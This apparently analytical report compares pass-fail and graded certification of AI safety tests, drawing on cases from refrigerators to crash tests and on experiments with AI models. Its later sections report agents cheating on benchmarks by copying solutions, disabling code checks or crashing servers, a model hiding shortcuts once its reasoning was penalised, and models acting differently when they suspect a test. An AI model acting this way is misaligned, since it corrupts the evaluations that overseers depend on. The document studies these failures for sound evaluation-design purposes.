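The table shows the effect of four repairs to the refusal test. Unless stated otherwise, each attempt uses 500 new prompts and the pass mark is 95%. For the model with a true rate of 94%, the last column shows how far the published score overstates that rate.

| Arrangement | Model at 94% passes | Model at 96% passes | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 17% | 87% | 0 |
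| Five attempts, best one counts | 61% | over 99% | 1.2 |
| Five attempts with 5,000 prompts each, best one counts | 0.7% | over 99% | 0.4 |
| Five attempts, best one counts, pass mark of 97% | 1% | 49% | 1.2 |
| Two attempts, best one counts | 32% | 98% | 0.6 |
| Five attempts, average counts | 2% | over 99% | 0 |

Larger samples help a pass-fail rule more than a graded score. Using ten times as many prompts almost eliminates lucky passes under a pass-fail rule but removes only two-thirds of the overstatement in a graded score. The benefit also depends on whether the new prompts add information. *Signal and Noise* (2025) finds diminishing returns on some benchmarks after about 1,000 questions. During training, a model's scores fluctuated more from one version to the next on one machine-written benchmark of over 30,000 questions than on a 300-question subset of another test.

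Adding a margin to the pass mark helps only a pass-fail rule, and it rejects about half of the models at 96% even after five attempts. A certifier that has already raised its pass mark to encourage investment may not need a margin. In the theorem's example with noise, the best pass mark is 1.07, about seven standard errors above the acceptable level, so an unacceptable model has almost no chance of passing by luck. Adding a margin to that mark would mainly make more developers give up.

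Limiting attempts helps both rules, but the certifier must decide when a modified model counts as new. If a trivial change earns another attempt, the limit has little effect. With a limit of one attempt, 13% of models at 96% would also fail through bad luck and have no second chance.

Reporting every attempt helps most under a graded score, because buyers can average the results themselves, which removes the overstatement. Under a pass-fail rule, disclosure changes the result only if the certifier bases its decision on the average. The chance that the model at 94% passes then falls from 61% to 2%, with no extra prompts. Under either rule, the certifier must run the tests itself or have another way to know about every attempt.

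Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how a certifier can count all the evidence and still let a developer stop whenever it likes. On the refusal test, the evidence could start at 1, rise by 2.1% with each refusal and fall by 40% with each harmful answer. For a model whose true rate is 95% or less, the chance of ever reaching a level a is at most 1/a. The certifier can then promise rewards r₁, r₂ and so on at levels a₁, a₂ and so on, provided that

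r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C

where C is what the developer pays to enter. A developer with an unacceptable model then can't expect to profit, however long it keeps testing.

With an entry cost of $1 million, a pass-fail rule could allow a release worth $50 million once the evidence reaches 50. A graded rule could allow a limited release worth $5 million at 10 and a full release worth another $45 million at 90. A model with a true score of 97% would need roughly 800 prompts under the pass-fail rule. Under the graded rule, it would need about 470 for the limited release and 920 for the full one, so the first release would come sooner and the full release later. A developer that changes its model has to pay the entry cost again and restart the evidence at 1, which prevents it from cheaply trying one version after another.

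## What happened under pass-fail and graded rules in other fields

There is little data comparing how AI developers respond to pass-fail and graded rules, but certifiers in other fields have used both for decades. Researchers have measured how appliance makers, medical students, schools, hospitals and carmakers prepared for rules they knew in advance.

### Refrigerators that just qualify

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for products that use little energy. A refrigerator earns it by using a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum for its type and size. The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the scheme, set this percentage at 10% until 2004, 15% until April 2008 and 20% after that. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, tracked the efficiency of full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011. Most models just met either the legal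 limit or the label's requirement, the bunching that the pass-fail theorem predicts. When the agency announced a stricter requirement, usually a year ahead, manufacturers brought out models that met it within the same year and later dropped those that no longer qualified.

Few models exceeded the mark unless a higher one was coming. Houde offers two explanations. Extra efficiency isn't profitable if enough buyers look only for the label, and manufacturers may also hold back improvements so that the agency will set the next mark lower.

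The lack of effort above the mark is a little surprising, because American law also requires a second label, EnergyGuide, that shows buyers each model's estimated running costs. EnergyGuide and the legal limit together amount to a minimum standard with scores above it, which is often the best rule in Xiao's model of a market. But buyers in that model pay for every gain they can see. Houde's earlier research found that some real buyers use the exact figures, others only check for the Energy Star label, and a large share ignore energy altogether.

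Houde estimated the label's value from refrigerators that lost it. In April 2008, the higher mark disqualified 1,193 of the 2,752 models one large retailer sold. Relative to other models, their list prices fell by 1.7% to 5.9%, depending on the method, and the prices customers paid fell by 0.9% to 2.9%. In 2010, another 21 models lost the label because of a faulty testing procedure, after a competitor reported that they used more electricity than their makers had stated. Their list prices fell by about 6%, although by then buyers could also see the corrected running costs. A price premium of a few percent was therefore enough to shape whole product ranges.

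The savings look real on average. Models that met the 2008 mark used 504 kilowatt-hours a year, 18% less than models that never qualified, even though they were slightly larger and more often had ice makers. However, these figures come from the manufacturers. For most of the scheme's history, a manufacturer could certify a model just by adding it to a list and sending the list to the agency. The agency moved towards independent testing only in 2010, after government investigators found the scheme too lenient.

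Clothes washers were an exception. They bunched at the mark in 2005 and 2006, but in later years labelled models tended to exceed it. Houde suggests that manufacturers find this mark harder to hit exactly because it combines energy and water use. Measurement error in AI safety tests would similarly blur bunching, so a certifier that saw no sharp spike at its pass mark could not conclude that developers were ignoring the mark.

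### An exam that stopped reporting scores

American medical students take an exam called Step 1, usually before they start working with patients. Until January 2022 they received a three-digit score as well as a pass or fail, and hospitals used the score to choose trainees. Since then students have received only a pass or fail. The exam kept a minimum standard but lost the scores above it, which makes the change the closest thing to a direct comparison of pass-fail and graded rules.

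USMLE's *Performance Data*, from the exam's organisers, gives these pass rates for people taking Step 1 for the first time:

| Candidates | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American MD schools | 98% | 96% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| American osteopathic schools | 96% | 94% | 89% | 87% | 86% | 89% |
| Schools in other countries | 87% | 82% | 74% | 72% | 73% | 75% |

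(Canadian candidates count with the Americans until 2024 and with other countries in 2025.)

The new rule may not have caused the fall in pass rates. USMLE also raised the pass mark from 194 to 196 on the day it stopped reporting scores, and many students changed their exam dates around the switch. Pass rates had already fallen in 2021, by five points for candidates from other countries, when everyone still received a score. Pass rates are also a poor measure of the rule's effect on students who would have passed comfortably and so lost their reason to aim higher.

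A sister exam for osteopathic students, COMLEX Level 1, provides better evidence. It switched to pass-fail in May 2022, but its organisers went on calculating the scores that they no longer reported. *Effect of COMLEX-USA Level 1 pass/fail score reporting on student stress* (2026) compares three years of first-time candidates, between 8,000 and 9,300 in each. One unit in this table is the standard deviation of scores over all three years:

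| Year | Pass rate | Average score | Standard deviation | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, scores reported | 92.2% | 0.23 | 1.13 | 4.42 |
| 2022–23, pass-fail | 90.6% | −0.10 | 0.98 | 4.13 |
| 2023–24, pass-fail | 93.0% | −0.11 | 0.85 | 3.83 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, these figures imply that the 10th-percentile score was about −1.2 both in the last year of reported scores and two years later, while the 90th-percentile score fell from about 1.7 to 1.0. Almost all of the decline was therefore among students well above the pass mark of about −1.4.

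There was no comparison group, and the pandemic disrupted these students' training, though it is hard to see why that would have hurt mainly the strongest. The students' own reports fit less well with the idea that strong students eased off. Of 7,309 who answered a survey in 2023–24, only 10% thought they had prepared less than they would have for a scored exam, while 16% thought they had prepared more. None of them had taken the scored version, so they were guessing. The 10% did have higher scores than the rest, as one would expect if the strong students had eased off.

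Records of what students did are more useful than their guesses. Denton and Gray (2026), in *Change in Medical Student Preparation for USMLE Step 1 after the Transition*, counted the practice questions that 449 students at one medical school answered in the six months before Step 1. The total hardly changed when the exam became pass-fail, going from 3,733 questions per student to 3,641, but the timing did. In early November, students had to pass a readiness test that predicts Step 1 results well. Over the next two months, students who would receive a score answered another 1,702 questions on average, and those who would receive only a pass or fail answered another 1,088.

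The pass-fail students had worked harder before the readiness test, and many seem to have eased off once they had good evidence that they would pass. First-time failures rose from 8 of 256 students to 14 of 193, too few to show how much easing off contributed. *Comparison of Medical students' preparation for the United States Medical Licensing Examination* found no significant change in average practice-test scores at another school. An AI developer that can run the certifier's test in-house gets the same kind of evidence as the pass-fail students, and could also stop investing in its result once it expects to pass.

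Hospitals still had to choose among applicants. The Step 1 score had been one of the most important factors in deciding whom to interview, according to *Importance of residency applicant factors based on specialty and demographics*. *The Changing Landscape of Pediatric Cardiology Fellowship Applications* reports that many educators responded by giving more weight to Step 2, a later exam still scored numerically, and to letters of recommendation and the national ranking of an applicant's medical school. *Tipping the Scales* found that plastic surgery programmes also changed their priorities significantly. Some of the competition therefore moved to another exam, and some to measures that depend more on whom an applicant knows and where they studied.

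### Pupils far from the mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, judged American schools largely by how many pupils reached a set level of proficiency in reading and mathematics. In Chicago, teachers decided which pupils would get help reaching that level. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) compared how scores changed for Chicago fifth graders of different abilities when the law arrived. They also looked at a similar local reform from 1996.

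Pupils in the middle of the range gained in both subjects after each reform. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach also cite a teacher's account of how a school chose whom to help. Staff first crossed off the children who would never pass, then those who would have passed if tested the next day, and gave extra teaching to the rest.

In the pass-fail theorem, developers far below the mark give up. Here the school made that decision for the pupil, because it had limited teaching time and earned nothing for improvement that fell short of the mark. If the law had credited schools with every pupil's progress, teachers would have had less reason to skip anyone, although they might have favoured the pupils who improved most easily.

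The evidence consists only of test scores, so some of the gains in the middle may have come from coaching for the test.

### A deadline that seems to have saved lives

The English target for emergency departments looks at least as crude. Since 2004, public hospitals have had to admit, discharge or transfer a required share of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, 98% at first and 95% from late 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average visit. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

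Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a large spike in the number of patients leaving just before the four-hour mark, and no such spike in data from a major American hospital.

Every hospital faced the target, and there were no good records from before it, so the researchers had no ordinary comparison group and used the bunching instead. They fitted a smooth curve to waiting times under 180 minutes and over 400 minutes, where they assumed the target made no difference, and used it to estimate how waiting times in between would have been distributed without the target. They then applied the same method to treatment and deaths, adjusting for the slower cases that the target had moved under the time limit.

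Patients in the affected range left 21 minutes (8%) sooner on average. Those who left before the mark but would have left after it without the target left 59 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. Gruber and colleagues reported the same 21-minute and 14% figures in the 2023 journal version.

Hospitals also gamed the target. Admissions to wards rose by 4.6 percentage points, but procedures and the length of hospital stays did not increase significantly. Hospitals apparently admitted many of the extra patients only to end their recorded wait in the emergency department. The government paid for these admissions, and the cost of treating affected patients rose by about 5%.

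Faster treatment is a likelier cause of the fall in deaths than the extra admissions, which might have helped by keeping patients under observation. The researchers found that deaths fell most for the diagnoses whose waiting times fell most, although admissions for those diagnoses rose no more than for others. They also found that when wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but saved about as many lives. Deaths from strokes and lung disease fell, but deaths from cancer, where an hour in an emergency department makes little difference, did not.

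The estimate would be biased if doctors had chosen healthier patients to hurry. There was no sign of this in patients' age or arrival by ambulance, and the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate would also be biased if staff had neglected quick cases to attend to patients near the deadline. Several checks showed no such effect on patients who would leave within three hours, but newly arrived patients with longer expected stays did wait longer when others were about to reach four hours. Falsified times seem to explain very little, since fewer than 1% of records look miscoded.

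It is more certain that the four-hour target saved lives than how many it saved. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 17,800 more patients survived for at least 30 days in 2012–13. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary of an earlier version by the IFS, a British research institute, gave about 15,000 fewer deaths. A separate study of more than five million patients in England also suggests that shorter waits save lives. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*. Sicker patients may wait longer for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the delays caused the deaths.

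The target probably worked despite the gaming because it applied to waiting times, which matter in themselves. Hospitals could cut some waits on paper by moving patients to a ward, but they also had to treat people faster, which was good for patients.

### Cars that are safer on one side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned the top grade.

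In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all with a good grade on the driver's side. One would have earned a good grade, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. The RAV4's two sides looked different with the bumper covers off, but two models that looked symmetrical also gave way much more on the passenger side, so the institute could not have found the problem by inspection.

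Drivers really were safer, so this isn't gaming as defined earlier. The manufacturers invested in what the test measured, and the result was as narrow as that of the Qwen model's refusal training. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles quickly. The sample was also small, with seven vehicles tested once each, and some of the differences were within normal variation.

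An older test suggests that the incentive still mattered. In the moderate overlap test, which involves 40% of the car's width, the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V did about as well on the passenger side as on the driver's. An IIHS engineer explained that countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side, and many models are sold worldwide. But no other organisation ran the small overlap test. After IIHS began grading the passenger side in 2017, five of seven small SUVs in one later round earned a good grade, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

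Grades did not prevent manufacturers from strengthening one side more than the other, and a pass-fail rule based on the same crash would have left the same gap. Under either rule, manufacturers would have had to strengthen both sides if the institute had picked the side to test at random just before each crash.

Graded scales also stop distinguishing between products once all of them earn the top grade. By 2016, no vehicle had earned less than the top grade, "good," in the moderate overlap test for more than four years.

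### How far AI developers resemble these cases

| Case | Who invested | Was the gain real? | What happened above the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star refrigerators | Manufacturers | Mostly, by their own figures | Little, until a higher mark was due |
| Step 1 and its sister exam | Mainly students who could not be sure of passing | Weak students' scores held steady on the sister exam | Strong students' scores fell |
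| Chicago schools | Teachers, for pupils near the mark | Perhaps, but only test scores show it | Mixed evidence |
| English emergency departments | Staff, for patients near four hours | Yes, with some gaming as well | Unknown, as the method assumes no change for quick cases |
| American crash grades | Carmakers, on the driver's side | Yes, but often only on the side tested | Nothing to gain beyond the top grade |

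Carmakers are the closest match to AI developers because they are a limited number of large companies that spend heavily on complex products and know in advance how one organisation will test them. Refrigerator makers are in a similar position. They may tend to hold back improvements, which could be a bigger problem in AI, where a certifier has only a handful of developers to judge by.

Pupils and medical students number in the thousands, and none of them can influence where the pass mark is set, so Chicago is more useful as an analogy for what happens inside a single developer. Suppose a company has one safety team and must pass separate tests on twenty kinds of harm, and its customers mainly want to know how many it passed. The team would do best to work on the tests the model is close to passing and neglect the kinds of harm where it is furthest behind. If the certifier instead barred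 release until the model passed all twenty tests, the team could not neglect any of them.

The emergency department target is the example least like a pre-release test, because it covers every patient during ordinary work. A closer equivalent in AI would be a deadline for fixing a reported jailbreak, which would apply to the protection itself and not to a test score.

The consequences of failing also differ. A refrigerator without the label and a car with a poor grade stay on sale, and a hospital that misses its target stays open. Only failing Step 1 can stop someone from advancing, and even then they can usually retake it. An AI developer that failed a safety gate could lose a release worth far more than a 6% difference in price, so it would have a stronger reason than any of these manufacturers to invest and to game the test.

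## Experiments on models trained toward an evaluation

Researchers who study hospitals and schools have to infer from indirect signs how much of an improvement was real. Researchers can measure this more directly in an AI model by testing it before and after training, both on the test its developer was preparing for and on one that played no part in the training.

### How much of a gain carries over

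The measure is a ratio:

carry-over = gain on a held-out test ÷ gain on the targeted test

If an experiment uses two tests, both have to measure the same property. In an invented example, a developer trains one copy of its model for a refusal test and gives a comparison copy the same amount of training on ordinary conversations.

| Model | Targeted test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | 80% |
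| After refusal training | 92% | 84% |
| Comparison copy | 83% | 81% |

Refusal training adds 10 points on the targeted test and 4 on the held-out test, so 40% of the gain carries over. The final scores are 8 points apart, but this overstates the gap that training created, because the model already scored 2 points lower on the held-out test before training. The comparison copy, which had no refusal training, also gained 1 point on each test. Subtracting that point leaves gains of 9 and 3, so 33% carries over.

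Noise easily distorts a ratio of two small differences. If each run uses 400 new prompts, the 4-point gain has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 9 points. With 4,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 2.3 and 5.7 points.

Carry-over estimates λ, the share of each point gained that is real. A certifier with a pass-fail rule can use it to help set the best pass mark when spending is part investment and part gaming. In the earlier exponential example, the best mark is 1.10 if λ is one third, compared with 0.47 if every point is real. A certifier that publishes scores could multiply gains by the same one third, counting a nine-point gain as three points of real improvement.

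The answer depends heavily on which held-out test the certifier picks. *GDPevo* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, learn from experience on business tasks. If the held-out tasks follow the same template as the training tasks, a gain may only mean that the agent has learned the template. If the two sets have nothing in common, a lack of improvement is uninformative, because the agent had no chance to learn anything useful. GDPevo therefore spreads simple rules across five training tasks in each group and combines them in new ways in five held-out tasks.

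A held-out test can also leak without anyone publishing it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes leaks through test items that share a source with the training data or nearly duplicate it, and through repeated use of the same held-out set. A developer with unlimited submissions learns a little about the hidden questions from each result.

### Practice for a type of test

A developer can prepare a model for a type of test without using any of the test's questions, for example by training it on other multiple-choice exams. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Newer models scored higher on tests of knowledge and mathematics than older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers gave all the models the same task-specific training.

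Whether training a model toward an evaluation counts as gaming depends on how people will use it. Training on multiple-choice questions, for instance, does little for a user who asks open-ended questions.

### Shortcuts during the test

Agents can also raise their own scores during a test. This can happen without the developer planning it, because training with an automatic grader rewards whatever the grader accepts.

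Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a test protocol valid if an agent can succeed only by using the ability the test is meant to measure. They had an AI model search the records of 2,385 test runs for shortcuts that had earned credit. On Frontier Science, a test of scientific problem-solving, the model found shortcuts in 67.0% of the 494 passing runs. In most of these, the agent had found the original paper and copied its solution. The model found no shortcuts in five of the other sets of runs.

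The search was fairly reliable. In a check on 53 Frontier Science runs, it flagged 29 of the 38 that people had marked as copied and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest ones. Copying also made a large difference to the scores. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403.

Some shortcuts look like ordinary good work. In one test, an agent must work out which variables in a data set cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, and a method that relied on this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018. Shao and colleagues built this case deliberately, so it shows how much a flaw can distort a score but not how often that happens.

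The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, found much lower rates when it searched its own records. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give these minimum estimates of how often a model solved a task by cheating:

| Test | How models cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
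| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up the later fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known flaws) | Crashed the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Shao and colleagues report a rate of 21.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only among runs already picked out as suspicious. This rate is not comparable with CAISI's two much lower figures, because of that selection and because the two teams tested different models.

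Failed attempts were far more common than successes. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked on Cybench had tried to guess an answer at least once, but none guessed correctly. Only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable models in the group, found Cybench answers online. CAISI's records date from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents are much better at searching.

At the cheating rates CAISI reported for SWE-bench Verified, cheating hardly affects either a pass-fail result or a graded score. On a test of 500 tasks, a rate of 0.3% is one or two tasks, which is less than the usual sampling error of about two percentage points. If two-thirds of passes come from copying, both kinds of result are poor evidence of what the model can do. On hacking tests, cheating makes a model look more dangerous than it is, as do leaked questions on ExploitBench.

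### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that reasoning for problems. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI found that an AI monitor that could read the reasoning was much better at catching shortcuts than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent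 Cheng's Shortform*.

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to how many shortcuts the model took, the figures imply the following for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The number of shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% fall in suspicious words therefore overstates even the loss of openness, perhaps because the model used fewer such words per mention.

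The targeted measure improved while the behaviour it was meant to track got worse. A certifier that counted suspicious words would have judged the model much safer. With a pass mark, it might have approved the model because of the change, and with a graded score, it would have rewarded each reduction in the count.

This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the fall in the first run, although one pair of runs can't show how large the effect usually is. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

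OpenAI's earlier work found that light training against a monitor of this kind could make agents behave better, so the share of improvement that is real may be larger for the first few points than for later ones. The formula for the best pass mark assumes that this share stays the same however much a developer improves its score. If the share falls instead, a developer that starts ten points below the mark will reach it with proportionally more gaming than one that starts two points below. That would be a reason not to set a very high mark, but the falling share remains a guess until someone measures carry-over at several stages of the same training run.

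### Safety training that carried over

Other training has improved behaviour on tests that the developer kept separate from it. *Reward Hacking* is an unofficial summary of part of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic's report on the new model's abilities and risks. It compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks that were separate from the environments in which Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. These tasks have no honest solution, so any apparent success must come from a shortcut.

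| Test | Told not to take shortcuts? | Opus 4.6 took one | Mythos Preview took one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer-use tasks | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer-use tasks | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better in all four comparisons, and the gap was larger when the testers told the models not to take shortcuts. All four coding figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 problems. If so, the fall from 45.0% to 37.5% is a difference of three problems and could easily be luck. The results on computer use are more convincing, at least when the models were given the instruction. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the figures can't show which part of the training helped, or what share of the gain in training carried over.

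Barmina and colleagues tested the same Qwen model before and after their refusal training. The training carried over very well to SORRY-Bench, but its carry-over to XSTest was negative, with the model refusing far fewer unsafe prompts than before. A certifier that held back only one of these tests would have confidently concluded that the training improved refusals or that it weakened them, depending on the test.

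This is more of a problem for a pass-fail rule based on a single average. If a certifier published the two results separately, a buyer could see that the model refused well on some subjects and badly on others. A pass-fail rule could avoid the same problem by setting a separate passing mark for each test.

### When a model recognises a test

A held-out test is a good guide only if the model behaves on it as it would in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

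A model can suspect a test without behaving any differently. Suppose that it suspects a test on a share r of test prompts and a share u of prompts in real use. It refuses a share a of harmful requests when it is suspicious and a share b when it isn't. Its test score then overstates its real refusal rate by

(r − u)(a − b)

The overstatement is zero if suspicion makes no difference to behaviour, or if the model is as suspicious in real use as in the test. In this invented example, a is 99% and b is 88%:

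| Suspicious in tests | Suspicious in real use | Test score | Real refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 96% | 20% | 98.6% | 90.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

A certifier with a pass mark of 95%, or even 98%, would approve the model in the middle row, although it refuses only 90.2% of harmful requests in real use. New secret questions wouldn't help either, because the model can recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. If training taught a model to behave well only when a prompt looked like a test, its gain on the targeted test could carry over fully to the held-out test but hardly at all to real use.

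*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains how an evaluator can tell the first two rows apart. The institute tests whether models would sabotage research, and some of its tasks are so unusual or serious that a model might reasonably suspect a test even if a real user set them. The result would then still be a fair guide, because the model would be just as suspicious in real use. Suspicion is more damaging when it comes from the artificial setting of the test. To separate the two causes, the institute compares how much suspicion models show in the test with how much they show in records of real tasks.

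An evaluator could also look only at the prompts on which the model wasn't suspicious. But at a suspicion rate of 96%, a test of 500 prompts leaves only 20, and a refusal rate of 88% on that few has a standard error of 7 points. The evaluator would need 12,500 prompts to be left with 500. It would also have to assume that the model always reveals its suspicion, which the Google run gives some reason to doubt.

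A graded score overstates safety in the same way. As with gaming in Frankel and Kartik's model, the harm comes from differences between those being evaluated. AI models vary in how often they suspect they are being tested and in how much they change their behavior when they do, so a more suspicious model can score higher than a safer one.

Engineers had to program the defeat devices that helped cars cheat on emissions tests. According to *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), similar behaviour can emerge in an AI model from training pressure alone, so it is harder for a certifier to deter by punishing developers for intentional gaming. The paper argues that evaluators should now assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test.

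### Private tests in a simulated market

Keeping a test private can also change what the score measures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks over 40 rounds. Each round, developers divided their budgets among research, safety and product work. Published scores influenced which models customers chose, but customers' satisfaction depended on the models' true abilities. In some runs, AI models made decisions for the developers, funders and a regulator, and in others these actors followed fixed rules.

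The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. When they made every benchmark private, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With AI decision-makers, the gap on those three widened in all ten runs.

This happened because the private tests weighted abilities somewhat differently than the public ones did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 0.5 on medical knowledge and 0.8 on general reasoning. It would score about 0.61 on a public clinical test that puts 65% of the weight on knowledge, and 0.65 on a private version that weights the two equally, although it is no better at medicine. With a pass mark of 0.63, it would fail the public test and pass the private one.

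Dave and colleagues checked this by running the simulation with private tests that kept the public weights. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern. Smaller changes to the weights moved the gaps less, but in the same directions.

The simulation is weaker evidence about incentives. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change in the gaps came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and hardly any came from developers building different models. The simulation therefore can't show whether secrecy would lead developers to invest instead of gaming the evaluation. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, and they offer the results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. If they counted only the customers who care most about safety, the gaps on four of the 13 benchmarks would switch between narrowing and widening.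 The simulation has no certifier that can block a release.

Differences in how the two tests weight subjects can also distort the carry-over measure. Suppose the targeted refusal test contains mostly requests about fraud, while the held-out test contains mostly requests about weapons. A small gain on the held-out test might mean only that the developer worked on fraud rather than gamed the test. An evaluator can check for this by reporting results for each subject separately, or by weighting the held-out prompts so that each subject counts as much as it does in the targeted test.

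## Safety gates for frontier models in practice

At most safety gates in the companies that build the most capable AI models, employees judge whether a model fits a written description of a dangerous ability. The companies seldom decide on a release by comparing one score with one pass mark. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. These written descriptions, called capability thresholds, are among the elements the policies share.

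### Three company frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Each area has a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is unusual because it contains a number. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

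A model that crosses a threshold moves on to a second gate, where OpenAI judges the safeguards around it. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and at the Critical level it requires such safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees both. A model can therefore get through if its measured abilities stay below the threshold or if the leadership judges its safeguards sufficient, and neither route has a numerical pass mark.

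Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same basic design. Its critical capability levels describe abilities that could cause severe harm without safeguards. Early-warning tests are meant to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the next step as a holistic assessment, in which staff identify the risks, analyse the model's abilities and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

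Anthropic used to have the strictest-sounding rule of the three. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version of its policy matched each capability level with a set of required protections. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026, and centres on regular risk reports, a roadmap of planned safety work, and rules for when and how outsiders review the reports.

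| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company examines | Dangerous abilities, then safeguards | Dangerous abilities, then overall risk | Overall risk, in a written report |
| What counts as crossing | The model fits a description of High or Critical ability | The model fits a critical capability level | Mostly a judgement about risk |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on an internal group's advice | The company's own governance bodies | The company, with outside review of some reports |
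| What follows | Stronger safeguards before release, or during development as well | Safeguards, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Safeguards and publication of the reasoning |

### How the companies revised their rules

OpenAI moved towards simple thresholds in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company cut its scale to two levels, each tied to specific commitments. But the revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

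A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the framework gave no details of the capability tests and did not yet specify what OpenAI would do at the Critical thresholds. The framework's stopgap was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. A model reached a Critical threshold about sixteen months later, though this had seemed remote in 2025.

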